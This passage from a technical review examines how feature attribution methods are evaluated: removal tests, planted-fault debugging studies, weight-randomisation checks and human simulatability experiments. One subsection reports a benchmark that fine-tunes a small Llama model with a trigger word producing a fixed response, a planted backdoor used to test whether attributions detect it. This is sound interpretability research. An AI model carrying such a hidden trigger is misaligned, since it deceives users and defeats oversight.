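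This may explain part of ROAR's results for attribution methods. Hooker and colleagues observed that the two successful variants seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that its own method came slightly behind Grad-CAM on ROAR and suggested that Grad-CAM's smoother maps might be the reason. Smoothing the method's own maps closed the gap. When maps differ in smoothness, a control that removes random blocks of a similar size is more informative than one that removes random pixels.

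### Preparing the model for missing features

Developers can also train a network on randomly masked inputs from the start, without using any attributions, so that inputs with missing features become ordinary cases. A 2021 paper by Hase, Xie and Bansal supports this approach. As Picard and colleagues summarise it, a model's output on an out-of-distribution input depends partly on its random starting weights, which users don't expect an explanation to reflect. With this training, the scores apply to the model that people will use, but the approach doesn't help with a model already in service.

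*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) briefly fine-tunes an existing model on inputs with random parts removed. Because the masks don't come from any attribution method, they can't leak class information the way ROAR's do, and one fine-tuned model works for every method being compared.

The test then limits how much it removes. Suppose an image has 100 patches, the attribution highlights 40, and the evaluator plans to remove a random half of those. That would be 20 patches. If the fine-tuning never removed more than 10% of an image, the test removes only 10. In general, with N features of which s are highlighted, a planned removal share α and a fine-tuning limit β, the share of highlighted features removed is

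$$\min\left(\alpha,\; \frac{\beta N}{s}\right)$$

The score is the resulting loss of accuracy. A companion score applies the same limit to the features that the attribution did not highlight.

To check the metric, Zheng and colleagues took an attribution and mixed in more and more noise, making six versions whose correct order they assumed they knew. The table gives the correlation between that order and the order each removal test produced. A value of 1 is perfect, and −1 means that the test preferred the noisiest versions. (The paper reports these correlations with the opposite sign.)

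| Images and starting attribution | Plain removal | ROAR | Random partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The test in the fourth column removes a random part of the highlighted region without fine-tuning the model. It matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so removing less at a time seems to account for much of the improvement. Fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. When the tests kept the highlighted pixels instead of removing them, all four ranked the six versions correctly on both image datasets.

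ROAR's failures with Grad-CAM are puzzling if it gives smoother maps better scores, because the noise-free Grad-CAM maps should be the smoothest of the six. Zheng and colleagues attribute the failures to information leaked by the masks and possibly to retraining that did not converge. Song and colleagues also got inconclusive results when they blurred Grad-CAM maps, so smoothness is evidently not the only influence on ROAR's scores.

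F-Fidelity is still open to the objection that fine-tuning changes the model. The change is presumably smaller than with retraining from scratch, but a network fine-tuned on images with missing patches may learn to rely on more of the image. The noise test is also fairly easy. A metric that can distinguish a clean map from a corrupted copy may still fail to rank two sensible methods that produce different maps.

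*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) limits the damage further by removing only one patch at a time and using a network trained to handle images with a missing patch. Its in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) is also meant to allow comparisons between models. The paper ranked 23 attribution methods with this score. Models designed to be explainable did much better than standard ones, and integrated gradients could outperform both the Grad-CAM family and methods that alter the input. Design choices that raised the score tended to lower the model's accuracy.

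In the benchmark, the signs of attributions also mattered more than researchers had assumed. But Blücher and colleagues got better results for gradient times input after discarding the signs. The two tests remove different amounts of the image and use differently trained networks, so both findings may be right for their own settings.

Removing one patch at a time keeps the images realistic but, like leave-one-out, can miss patches that duplicate each other. Removing more at once would reveal the redundancy but make the images less realistic.

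### Removing words from text

In text, an evaluator can delete a word, replace it with a mask token, or keep its position and set its embedding to zero, where an embedding is the list of numbers by which a network represents a word or word piece. Deletion can leave an ordinary sentence with a different meaning. Without "not", "The film was not good" becomes "The film was good", so deletion adds evidence for the opposite answer as well as removing a word. Mask tokens avoid this problem and suit models such as BERT, which were trained to fill in masked words. Models such as Llama were trained to predict the next word, so they have not learned to process mask tokens.

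The out-of-distribution problem may be milder for some text models. In the noise test by Zheng and colleagues, plain removal ranked the six versions correctly for a recurrent network on SST2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and F-Fidelity did no better. The experiment did not include large language models, so it is weak evidence about them.

The "soft" tests that Huang and Chan ran on Llama and Mistral remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. Correcting for the amount of text kept strongly affects the results. On IMDb film reviews with Llama, the original test, which lacked this correction, kept about 8 words on average for one method, around 20 for most gradient-based methods and 80 for the random control. The random control beat every method on the score for keeping important words except Huang and Chan's own, which kept 62 words. When all methods kept the same expected share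 of the text, the random control came last on that score for IMDb with both models.

Huang and Chan acknowledge that controlling the amount of text does not make the altered text natural, and their results suggest it too. The removal score divides the change in the model's output by the change from zeroing the whole input, so it could not exceed 1 if zeroing everything were the most extreme change. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, every method averaged more than 1.5 with one of the two models. Zeroing some of the words changed that model's output more than zeroing all of them, so an empty input is a poor reference point for it.

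With language models, evaluators also have to choose whether the network recomputes its attention weights after a word is removed. It normally does, which changes how it processes the remaining words. Huang and Chan also offer a version that freezes the weights at their values for the original text. Freezing the weights isolates the content that the removed words supplied, while recomputing them includes the network's adjustment to the words' absence, which is closer to what would happen if someone changed the text.

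Even with the amount of text controlled, the removal score did not reliably separate attributions from chance. On SST2, the random control had the best score of all nine methods with one model (0.466) and the second-best with the other (0.312, against 0.315 for the best method). Huang and Chan found that methods generally beat the random control only when the expected share of words exceeded about half. They leave open whether the models need that much context to do the task or the attributions rank the top words in the wrong order.

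## Debugging tasks with planted faults

In a debugging test, the evaluator deliberately adds an error to the data or the model and checks whether the attribution reveals it. The evaluator therefore knows part of the right answer in advance, and often doesn't need to remove any features. For example, if every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it, and the network has learned to recognise birds by the sky, a faithful attribution for "bird" should put weight on the sky.

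The evaluator also has to confirm that the fault changed the model's behaviour. A network trained on birds against blue sky may still have learned to recognise wings and beaks, and an attribution that ignored the sky would then be correct.

### How the planted feature changes the result

Suppose someone plants a shortcut in the training data of the three-feature model f = max(0.6a, 0.3b) + 0.4c, and the evaluator explains the prediction with all three features present. The table shows what the evaluator can learn from the three correct attributions if the shortcut is c or if it is b.

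| Planted shortcut | Measure | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Add-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | Score | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| c | Rank among the features | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| c | Share of total attribution | 57% | 40% | 31% |
| b | Score | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| b | Rank among the features | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | Share of total attribution | 0% | 15% | 23% |

Of the three methods, leave-one-out is the best at finding c and the worst at finding b. All three fail on b if the evaluator counts only how often the planted feature ranks first.

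Leave-one-out correctly gives b a score of zero when a is present, because removing b then makes no difference to the output. But the model has still learned the shortcut. In a case with b and c but without a, removing b lowers the output from 0.7 to 0.4, so leave-one-out gives b a score of 0.3. The choice of cases to explain can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

### Four kinds of fault

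Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested attribution methods on image classifiers with four kinds of fault: a misleading background, wrong training labels, weights reset to random values, and inputs from outside the training distribution.

For the background fault, they placed every bird on a photograph of sky and every dog on a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. The network sorted empty backgrounds into sky and bamboo with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the shortcut. They then compared the maps of fifteen methods with an ideal map that put all the weight on the background. For this they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when the images are identical.

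Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored 0.06 and 0.08, although both had done far better than random removal in the ROAR experiments by Hooker and colleagues. When Adebayo and colleagues weighted the ideal map by the method's own attribution for the empty background, every method scored at least 0.78, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. They conclude that the methods identify the shortcut. That conclusion seems fair for most of the methods, but the weighted comparison partly compares a method's output with itself, so it is weak evidence that VarGrad identifies the shortcut.

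In one study, researchers flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For each mislabelled image, they compared the attribution map from the resulting network with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so someone looking at the maps would be unlikely to notice the error.

This may not be a failure of the attributions. A network trained to call a particular dog a bird can still be responding to the dog, and an attribution shows which pixels mattered, not whether the label was right. Ranking the training examples by their influence on the model may suit this fault better. In a small trial in the same paper, finding the mislabelled examples this way meant checking an average of 11% of the training set.

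For the weight fault, the team reset the layers of an ImageNet network to random values, starting with the one nearest the output. Guided backpropagation and several related methods produced almost the same maps even after the upper layers had been reset. This test repeats the earlier weight-randomisation check, which is itself disputed.

To test unfamiliar inputs, they gave pictures of clothing to networks trained on other things, such as handwritten digits or ImageNet photographs. They compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothing. For the ImageNet network, some of the results were:

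| Method | Visual similarity (SSIM) | Rank correlation of pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.57 | −0.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | −0.00 |
| LIME | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| VarGrad | 0.87 | 0.03 |

The maps looked moderately or very similar, but for most methods their pixel rankings were unrelated. A program that compared the rankings would therefore have detected the fault, which a person looking at the maps might miss. But the comparison requires a second network trained on the right kind of data, and someone who had that network would have little reason to use the faulty one.

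### The 54-person study

Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use attributions to reject a faulty model. They recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list, more than 80% of whom reported some experience with machine learning. The participants played quality-assurance testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps. They then rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

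The models classified ten dog breeds. One model was sound, one had its top layer reset, and one was trained on randomised labels. Another had learned to associate each breed with a background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees. In the fifth condition, the sound model had to classify breeds it had never seen.

Participants rejected the models with randomised labels or a reset top layer, and the model facing unfamiliar breeds. They did so mainly because the predictions were wrong, and rarely because of the maps. The background shortcut was a harder test of the attributions, because the photographs included the expected backgrounds and the predictions gave little warning. The average ratings were:

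| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| Background shortcut | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

With the gradient and SmoothGrad, participants rated the faulty model much lower than the sound one, although some would still have sold it. With integrated gradients, they rated it slightly higher. For each method, most participants said the faulty model's maps did not highlight the part of the image they expected, but many did not treat this as a reason to reject the model.

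The study may underestimate how useful attribution maps are, because people can recognise dog breeds and so could judge the predictions directly. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that participants might rely more on the maps in a task they know nothing about. The reported analysis also compares the three methods only with one another, not with predictions alone, so it doesn't show how much the maps helped.

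### Faults that nobody suspects

An evaluator who plants a hospital tag in an X-ray knows to look at the tag, but a user may not. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this difference in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class.

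Each model was checked with a "spurious score". This is the share of untagged images, initially assigned to other classes, that the model moves to the tagged class when the tag is added. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as faulty, and models that scored below 0.1 for every class and every planted signal counted as normal.

Comparing faulty and normal models makes it possible to measure false alarms. On images with the tag, a useful method should highlight it for the faulty model and not for the normal one. The table gives each map's similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag:

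| Task and model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, model uses the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, model ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dogs, model uses the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, model ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

All four methods found the tag when the model used it, and guided backpropagation did best. But they also highlighted the tag when the model ignored it. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal more closely when the model ignored the tag than when the model used it. Reporting only the detection scores would have made the methods seem much more useful than they were.

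A user who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without it. To simulate this, Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and normal models' maps for clean images. On the hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other methods. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown fault, but on their own scale values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so most methods' maps did differ between the models. Users would still be unlikely to find the fault, because they normally have only one model and can't make this comparison. Even if they could, a difference on a clean image wouldn't point to a tag that isn't there.

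All the methods failed on the blurred background, even when the evaluator knew about it. This may be partly because blur has no distinctive outline for a map to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues report that Zhou and others, in a separate benchmark, also found attributions ineffective for faults that are not visible. They also describe a similar study of text classifiers by Bastings and others, in which the best attribution method depended on the task and the type of shortcut.

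The 2022 paper included a study with 200 participants, some of whom had been warned about the possible shortcuts. This time, a control group saw only predictions. For the faulty models, the median rating was 4 in the control group and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not participants had been warned. The maps seem to have made people less confident, but not enough to reject the model. The median was as low as 2 only among participants who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures a model's dependence on a concept chosen by the user.

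These results support a limited use for attributions, which is to check for a visible shortcut that someone already suspects. They can compute attributions on images that contain the shortcut, for the class it is supposed to indicate. Given the false alarms, it would be sensible to confirm a positive result by adding the suspected feature to other images and checking whether the predictions change.

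### The weight-randomisation check

The weight-randomisation check uses the most drastic fault, which is to destroy what the model has learned, and tests whether the attribution changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, carry it out as follows:

1. Compute the attribution for an image with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random values and compute the attribution again.
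3. Continue down through the network, one layer or block at a time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Compare each new attribution with the original by rank correlation and by visual similarity.

They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact, to find out which layers an attribution depends on.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed as random weights replaced the network's trained ones. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps, failed because their maps stayed almost the same. Integrated gradients and gradient times input had mixed results. On a photograph of a bird, their maps still showed the bird's outline after several blocks of weights had been randomized. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to zero almost immediately when signs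 were included.

This happens because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose an image has pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1). If the trained gradient is (2, −1, 3, 1), gradient times input is (0, 0, 3, 1). If random weights change the gradient to (−3, 2, −2, 1), the product is (0, 0, −2, 1). Both maps show the shape of the object, even though the gradients have little in common. The effect is strongest for images with large areas of zero, such as handwritten digits on a black background. An evaluator who drops the signs before comparing maps could therefore fail a method that would have passed with the signs kept.

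Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. An edge detector uses no model, but its output can look like a convincing explanation because objects have edges. This similarity may also help explain why guided backpropagation was so good at finding the hospital tag, which has sharp edges, and so prone to false alarms.

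A related check randomises the labels instead of the weights. The evaluator trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its attribution maps with those of a normally trained network. The gradient maps changed substantially. The guided backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted most of a digit, so they would probably look reasonable to someone who didn't know the labels were meaningless.

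#### What passing or failing means

Passing the check is easy. If we replace the three coefficients in the small model, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.4, with 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, all three attributions change:

| Attribution | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | (0.3, 0, 0.4) | (0, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Shapley | (0.45, 0.15, 0.4) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) |
| Add-one | (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) | (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) |

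All three pass, so the check gives no reason to prefer one of them. A method that returned new random numbers every time would also pass. If an evaluator ranked methods by how much their maps changed, this random method could come first.

An attribution method that produces similar maps for a trained network and a random one fails the sanity check, but the method may not be faulty. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network may respond to it too, because even untrained layers can pick up shapes. Similar maps could then be correct for both networks. In causal terms, the task is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the evaluator uses.

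To separate the two explanations, Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the trained network has to use only part of the image. One dataset combined digits with geometric shapes, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. A second dataset paired photographs from two groups of ImageNet classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from the first group determined the label. In the examples they show, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, while the maps from untrained networks looked different. Guided backpropagation passed the check on these tasks, as the gradient did.

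This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on the model, but it does not fully explain the original failure. The gradient had changed on the same images and networks where guided backpropagation had not, so the choice of task can't be the only reason for the difference. The two findings are compatible if guided backpropagation mainly reflects the lower layers. It was insensitive to the upper layers in the 2020 experiments, and Yona and Greenfeld designed their tasks so that the lower layers of a trained network would differ from those of a random one. Their evidence is also mostly example maps, which are a weak basis for ranking methods.

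*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticizes another part of the procedure, starting the randomization at the top of the network. While only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still respond more strongly to a bird than to empty sky, and some of that difference can reach the output. Even an accurate attribution for the partly randomized network may therefore resemble the one for the original network. The evaluator doesn't know how much the map should change, so a smaller change doesn't necessarily indicate a worse attribution method.

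Randomising all the layers at once avoids these partly trained networks, and an edge detector is a useful control. But neither step establishes how much the correct maps should differ. Using the check to investigate a method whose maps hardly change is therefore safer than using it to rank methods whose maps do change.

Researchers still sometimes draw stronger conclusions from randomisation tests than the tests support. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found low similarity between its model's maps before and after randomisation, and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The result shows that the maps depend on the weights, but such maps could still highlight the wrong regions.

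### Models with known behaviour

Evaluators can avoid some of these uncertainties by writing the model themselves. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) do this in *XAI-Units*, a benchmark that pairs synthetic datasets with small networks whose weights they set by hand. Each pair isolates one kind of behaviour, much as a unit test in software checks one function. They contrast this with earlier benchmarks such as BAM (Yang and Kim, 2019), which used synthetic data but, by their classification, did not provide correct attributions.

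In the "conflicting features" test, one feature can cancel another. For example, a normal temperature might usually lower a patient's predicted risk, but not if the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. In the "pertinent negatives" test, a value of zero carries information, like a heart rate of zero. The "irrelevant features" in another test raise the scores of all classes equally, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. The table shows the average error for the hand-built models, with lower values better:

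| Test | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley sampling | Kernel SHAP | LIME (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflicting features | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| Interacting features | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| Pertinent negatives | 11.899 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.355 | 0.064 |
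| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.352 | 0.064 |
| Irrelevant features | 0 | 0 | 62.915 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every method passes the weighted-sum test, but no method passes every test. Gradient times input does poorly when an input of zero is meaningful, because multiplying by zero makes the score zero. In the conflicting-features test, the features cancel each other, which pushes the gradients inside the network to zero, so gradient-based methods score both features too low. These methods did better on trained networks, where the error for integrated gradients fell from 0.175 to 0.060. Lee and colleagues suspect that trained networks spread the conflict over many neurons, so the gradients do not all vanish.

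The paper attributes the poor results of Kernel SHAP and LIME to approximating nonlinear models linearly. This can't be the whole explanation for Kernel SHAP, because with enough samples its linear fit gives the exact Shapley values, which Shapley sampling also estimates. The large difference between the Kernel SHAP and Shapley sampling columns presumably comes from estimation error, so the benchmark scores partly reflect the software and its settings.

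DeepLIFT's huge error also came from a software problem. The popular Captum library applied a normalisation step to class probabilities, while the original method applies it to the raw scores from which the network computes them. When Lee and colleagues applied the step to the raw scores, the error fell to zero. This is a good reason to run a few known-answer tests before using an attribution library, even if nobody intends to publish a comparison.

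As with other synthetic data, the correct attributions depend on how attribution is defined. Lee and colleagues derived them by replacing inputs with reference values, usually zero. A method that splits the joint effect of interacting features differently can therefore have a nonzero error.

#### A trigger word in a language model

*XAI-Units* also plants a fault in a language model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, to give one fixed response whenever a prompt contains a trigger word. The attribution for that response should therefore highlight the trigger. They made an ordinary version and a second version that responds to the trigger more reliably but is worse at other tasks. Higher scores mean that more of the attribution falls on the trigger word:

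| Method | Ordinary version | More reliable version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Leave-one-out has an advantage here because a single word controls the response and nothing can replace it. It would lose that advantage if the word appeared twice and one copy were enough to trigger the response. Integrated gradients may do badly because it moves gradually between inputs, while text has no intermediate states between words.

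The methods rank in the same order on both models, which makes the ranking more credible. However, the scores for the ordinary version are all close to zero. Either the methods missed the trigger or the model had not learned to depend on it strongly enough, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

The image tests have the same ambiguity. The networks classified shapes on textured backgrounds, and in the balanced dataset each background was equally common for every shape. Integrated gradients put 95% of its attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network but only 68% for a vision transformer. Lee and colleagues suspect that the transformer used more of the background, but the method might also work less well on transformers.

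### Whether the model learned the fault

In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) use the network itself to generate the planted feature. They keep its weights fixed, start with an image of random noise, and adjust the pixels in one patch until the network gives a chosen output. The patch affects the output by construction, so they don't have to assume that the network learned to use it.

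The same procedure can create a patch that the network should not get credit for using. Write p for a patch that activates class a, n for a second patch that activates some other class, and F for the output for class a. While generating n, the procedure also minimises

$$\big(F(p,n)-F(p)\big)^2+\big(F(n)-F(\text{neither})\big)^2$$

If both terms are close to zero, adding n hardly changes the output for class a, whether or not p is present, so an attribution for class a should give n no weight. Another version creates two patches that are each sufficient for the same output. Khakzar and colleagues want both patches to receive equal credit. Leave-one-out would fail this test because it gives duplicates no credit.

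This approach gives the evaluator much better control over the right answer, but the images are artificial patches on random noise. An attribution method that handles them correctly may still fail on photographs, where the evidence is spread over ordinary objects and backgrounds.

Planted faults in real photographs may also be easier to find than natural ones. In the experiment with birds and dogs, the background predicted the class perfectly, and the network learned this association almost perfectly. A natural shortcut may apply to only some of the images, and the model may combine it with legitimate evidence. It may also lack a clear location, as did the blur that attributions failed to reveal.

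Checking that the model learned the fault can make this problem worse, because only strong faults pass. Suppose a lender approves applications that score at least 0.65 on the three-feature model, and all combinations of features are equally common. Among refused applications that lack c, adding it turns three out of four into approvals, so c has a spurious score of 0.75. Adding b to those that lack b turns only one out of three into an approval, for a score of about 0.33. Both scores are below the 0.85 that the 2022 experiments required of a faulty model, even though both features can change the lender's decision.

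## Tests of whether an attribution helps predict the model

An explanation of a model should make the model easier to predict, a property researchers call simulatability. They test it by explaining some of a model's predictions to people, then asking them what the model will output for other inputs. The right answer is whatever the model outputs, so the evaluator doesn't have to know which features mattered. Participants in the 54-person debugging study were instead asked whether a model was ready to sell, a judgment that depends partly on how cautious each participant is.

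Simulatability measures whether an explanation is useful, which requires more than faithfulness. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that a complete list of a network's weights would be perfectly faithful but too complicated to help anyone. A simple, inaccurate explanation would be easy to follow but would lead people to wrong predictions.

### How to test people fairly

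If people can see an explanation while they predict, it may give the answer away. LIME's output, for example, includes a predicted probability that usually reveals what the model decided. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained one set of examples and tested people on another. In their "forward" test, each participant:

1. studied 16 examples with their true labels and the model's predictions;
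2. predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs;
3. studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations;
4. predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

In the "counterfactual" test, participants saw an input and the model's prediction for it, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of the input. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. Both tests measure the change in participants' accuracy between the two rounds.

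Participants can also succeed by ignoring the model and giving the answer they believe is true. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who always knows the true label will predict its output 90% of the time without understanding the model. In the forward test, Hase and Bansal used equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions, which cuts that person's score to 50%.

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students, using one model that classified film reviews and another that predicted from tabular data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared LIME with four other kinds of explanation, such as simple rules and similar examples. On the tabular data, LIME raised students' accuracy in predicting the model's output by 11 points from an average of 71%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 20 points. On the film reviews, it raised accuracy by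 1 point, with an interval of −9 to 11. The only other clear gain was 9.5 points for similar examples in the counterfactual test. With 20 such comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, one would be expected to appear significant by chance even if no explanation helped, so even LIME's gain on the tabular data needs replication.

Colin and colleagues criticise this design because the same people answered the same questions twice, always without explanations first, so some of the gain could come from practice. Practice can't have helped much on the film reviews, where the average change ranged from −1.9 to 3.8 points across the five methods. But using different people for each condition avoids the problem and lets researchers test a new method later without repeating the whole study.

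### Where attribution maps helped

Colin and colleagues took this approach with 1,150 online participants, of whom about 240 passed the screening for each of three tasks. Participants saw five images with the model's predictions and, in most conditions, attribution maps. They then predicted the model's output for seven new images without maps, and repeated the procedure twice with other images. A baseline group saw no maps. A control group saw maps from a program that highlighted visually striking regions without using the model, in case having something extra to look at made people try harder.

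Write f(x) for the model's output, ψ_K(x) for the prediction of a person who has studied K images with explanations, and ψ₀(x) for that of a person who has studied the same images without them. The usefulness of the explanations is

$$\text{Utility}_K = \frac{P\big(\psi_K(x)=f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi_0(x)=f(x)\big)}$$

A value above 1 means that the explanations helped. In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves mainly by the background. In the second, it classified leaves from two plant families that people can't separate by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table combines the results of the three sessions:

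| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The top three methods in the first column were significantly better than no explanation. For leaves, SmoothGrad, the gradient and integrated gradients were also significantly better, but no method helped with foxes. After the last session on huskies and wolves, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the model's output correctly 84% of the time, compared with 63% for the baseline group.

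Colin and colleagues suspect that the maps failed on foxes because they show which regions influence the model but not which features it responds to in them. A map that highlights the ears doesn't show whether the network responds to pointed ears or to broad ones. In support, they found that methods were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike. This explanation is plausible, but the three tasks also differed in other ways, and the maps failed on only one.

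### Whether automatic scores predicted human performance

The same study compared usefulness with the deletion score and found a weak, possibly negative relationship. The least useful methods for huskies and leaves were among the best on deletion. Faithfulness beyond a certain point may not help people, or deletion may measure faithfulness badly, which is quite plausible given the effects of the removal rule. People may also find the concentrated maps that deletion favours hard to read. For huskies and wolves, maps were more useful when they were simpler, as measured by how much their image files could be compressed. All of these relationships are estimated imprecisely because each task included only six methods.

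Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested a different skill. Their 320 lay participants saw a photograph, the model's label and its confidence, and had to decide whether the label was right. They already knew the model's output, so the study measured how well they could spot its mistakes. Average accuracy, including on images altered to fool the model, was:

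| What participants saw besides the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Confidence and extremal-perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Confidence and map of the most conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Confidence and three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Extremal perturbation is an attribution method that searches for a small region that keeps the model's confidence high. A separate program that ignored the classifier produced the map of the most conspicuous object, yet the map did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM may therefore have given people little usable information about the classifier on ImageNet. Similar training images helped more on ImageNet but made people less accurate on dog breeds. In a small follow-up on ImageNet, machine-learning researchers also did better with similar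 images (77% for six people) than with Grad-CAM (68% for five people).

Nguyen and colleagues then correlated human accuracy with the Pointing Game and two measures of how well a map overlaps a box around the object. The correlations were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case. These scores measure whether a map highlights the object, so the result is only weak evidence about faithfulness metrics. They also compared scores across images within one method, using only images the model had classified correctly. A metric could correlate poorly with human accuracy in that comparison and still identify the more useful of two methods.

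Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction, but did not compute automatic scores. The ratings did not reliably predict who would answer correctly. For text, an increase from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model.

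Faithfulness metrics may still detect attributions that misdescribe a model, so this evidence doesn't show that they are useless. But a good deletion score doesn't justify claiming that people will understand a model better. Colin and colleagues estimate that testing one method on one of their tasks costs about $50, so cost is often a weak reason not to run a study.

### Training a student model instead

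People can study only a few dozen examples, which makes small differences between methods hard to detect. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) replaces them with a student model that learns to imitate the model being explained, the teacher. One version of the student trains only on texts and the teacher's predictions. Another is also given the 10% of words in each training text that an attribution method ranks highest. Neither version gets explanations during the test, and the method's score is how much its explanations increase the student's agreement with the teacher.

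Pruthi and colleagues passed on the highlighted words either by training the student to put its attention weights on them or by giving it a second task of predicting which words the attribution method had highlighted. A BERT student trained on 1,000 film reviews without explanations agreed with a BERT teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. With the first approach, agreement was 93.9% when the highlighted words came from the teacher's attention weights, 92.6% with integrated gradients, 91.3% with LIME and 90.6% with random words.

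This design guards against an obvious way to cheat. An explanation could mark the first words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one, which would reveal the answer to anyone who saw it during the test. Students who learned from such explanations reached only 82.8%, because they saw no marks during the test.

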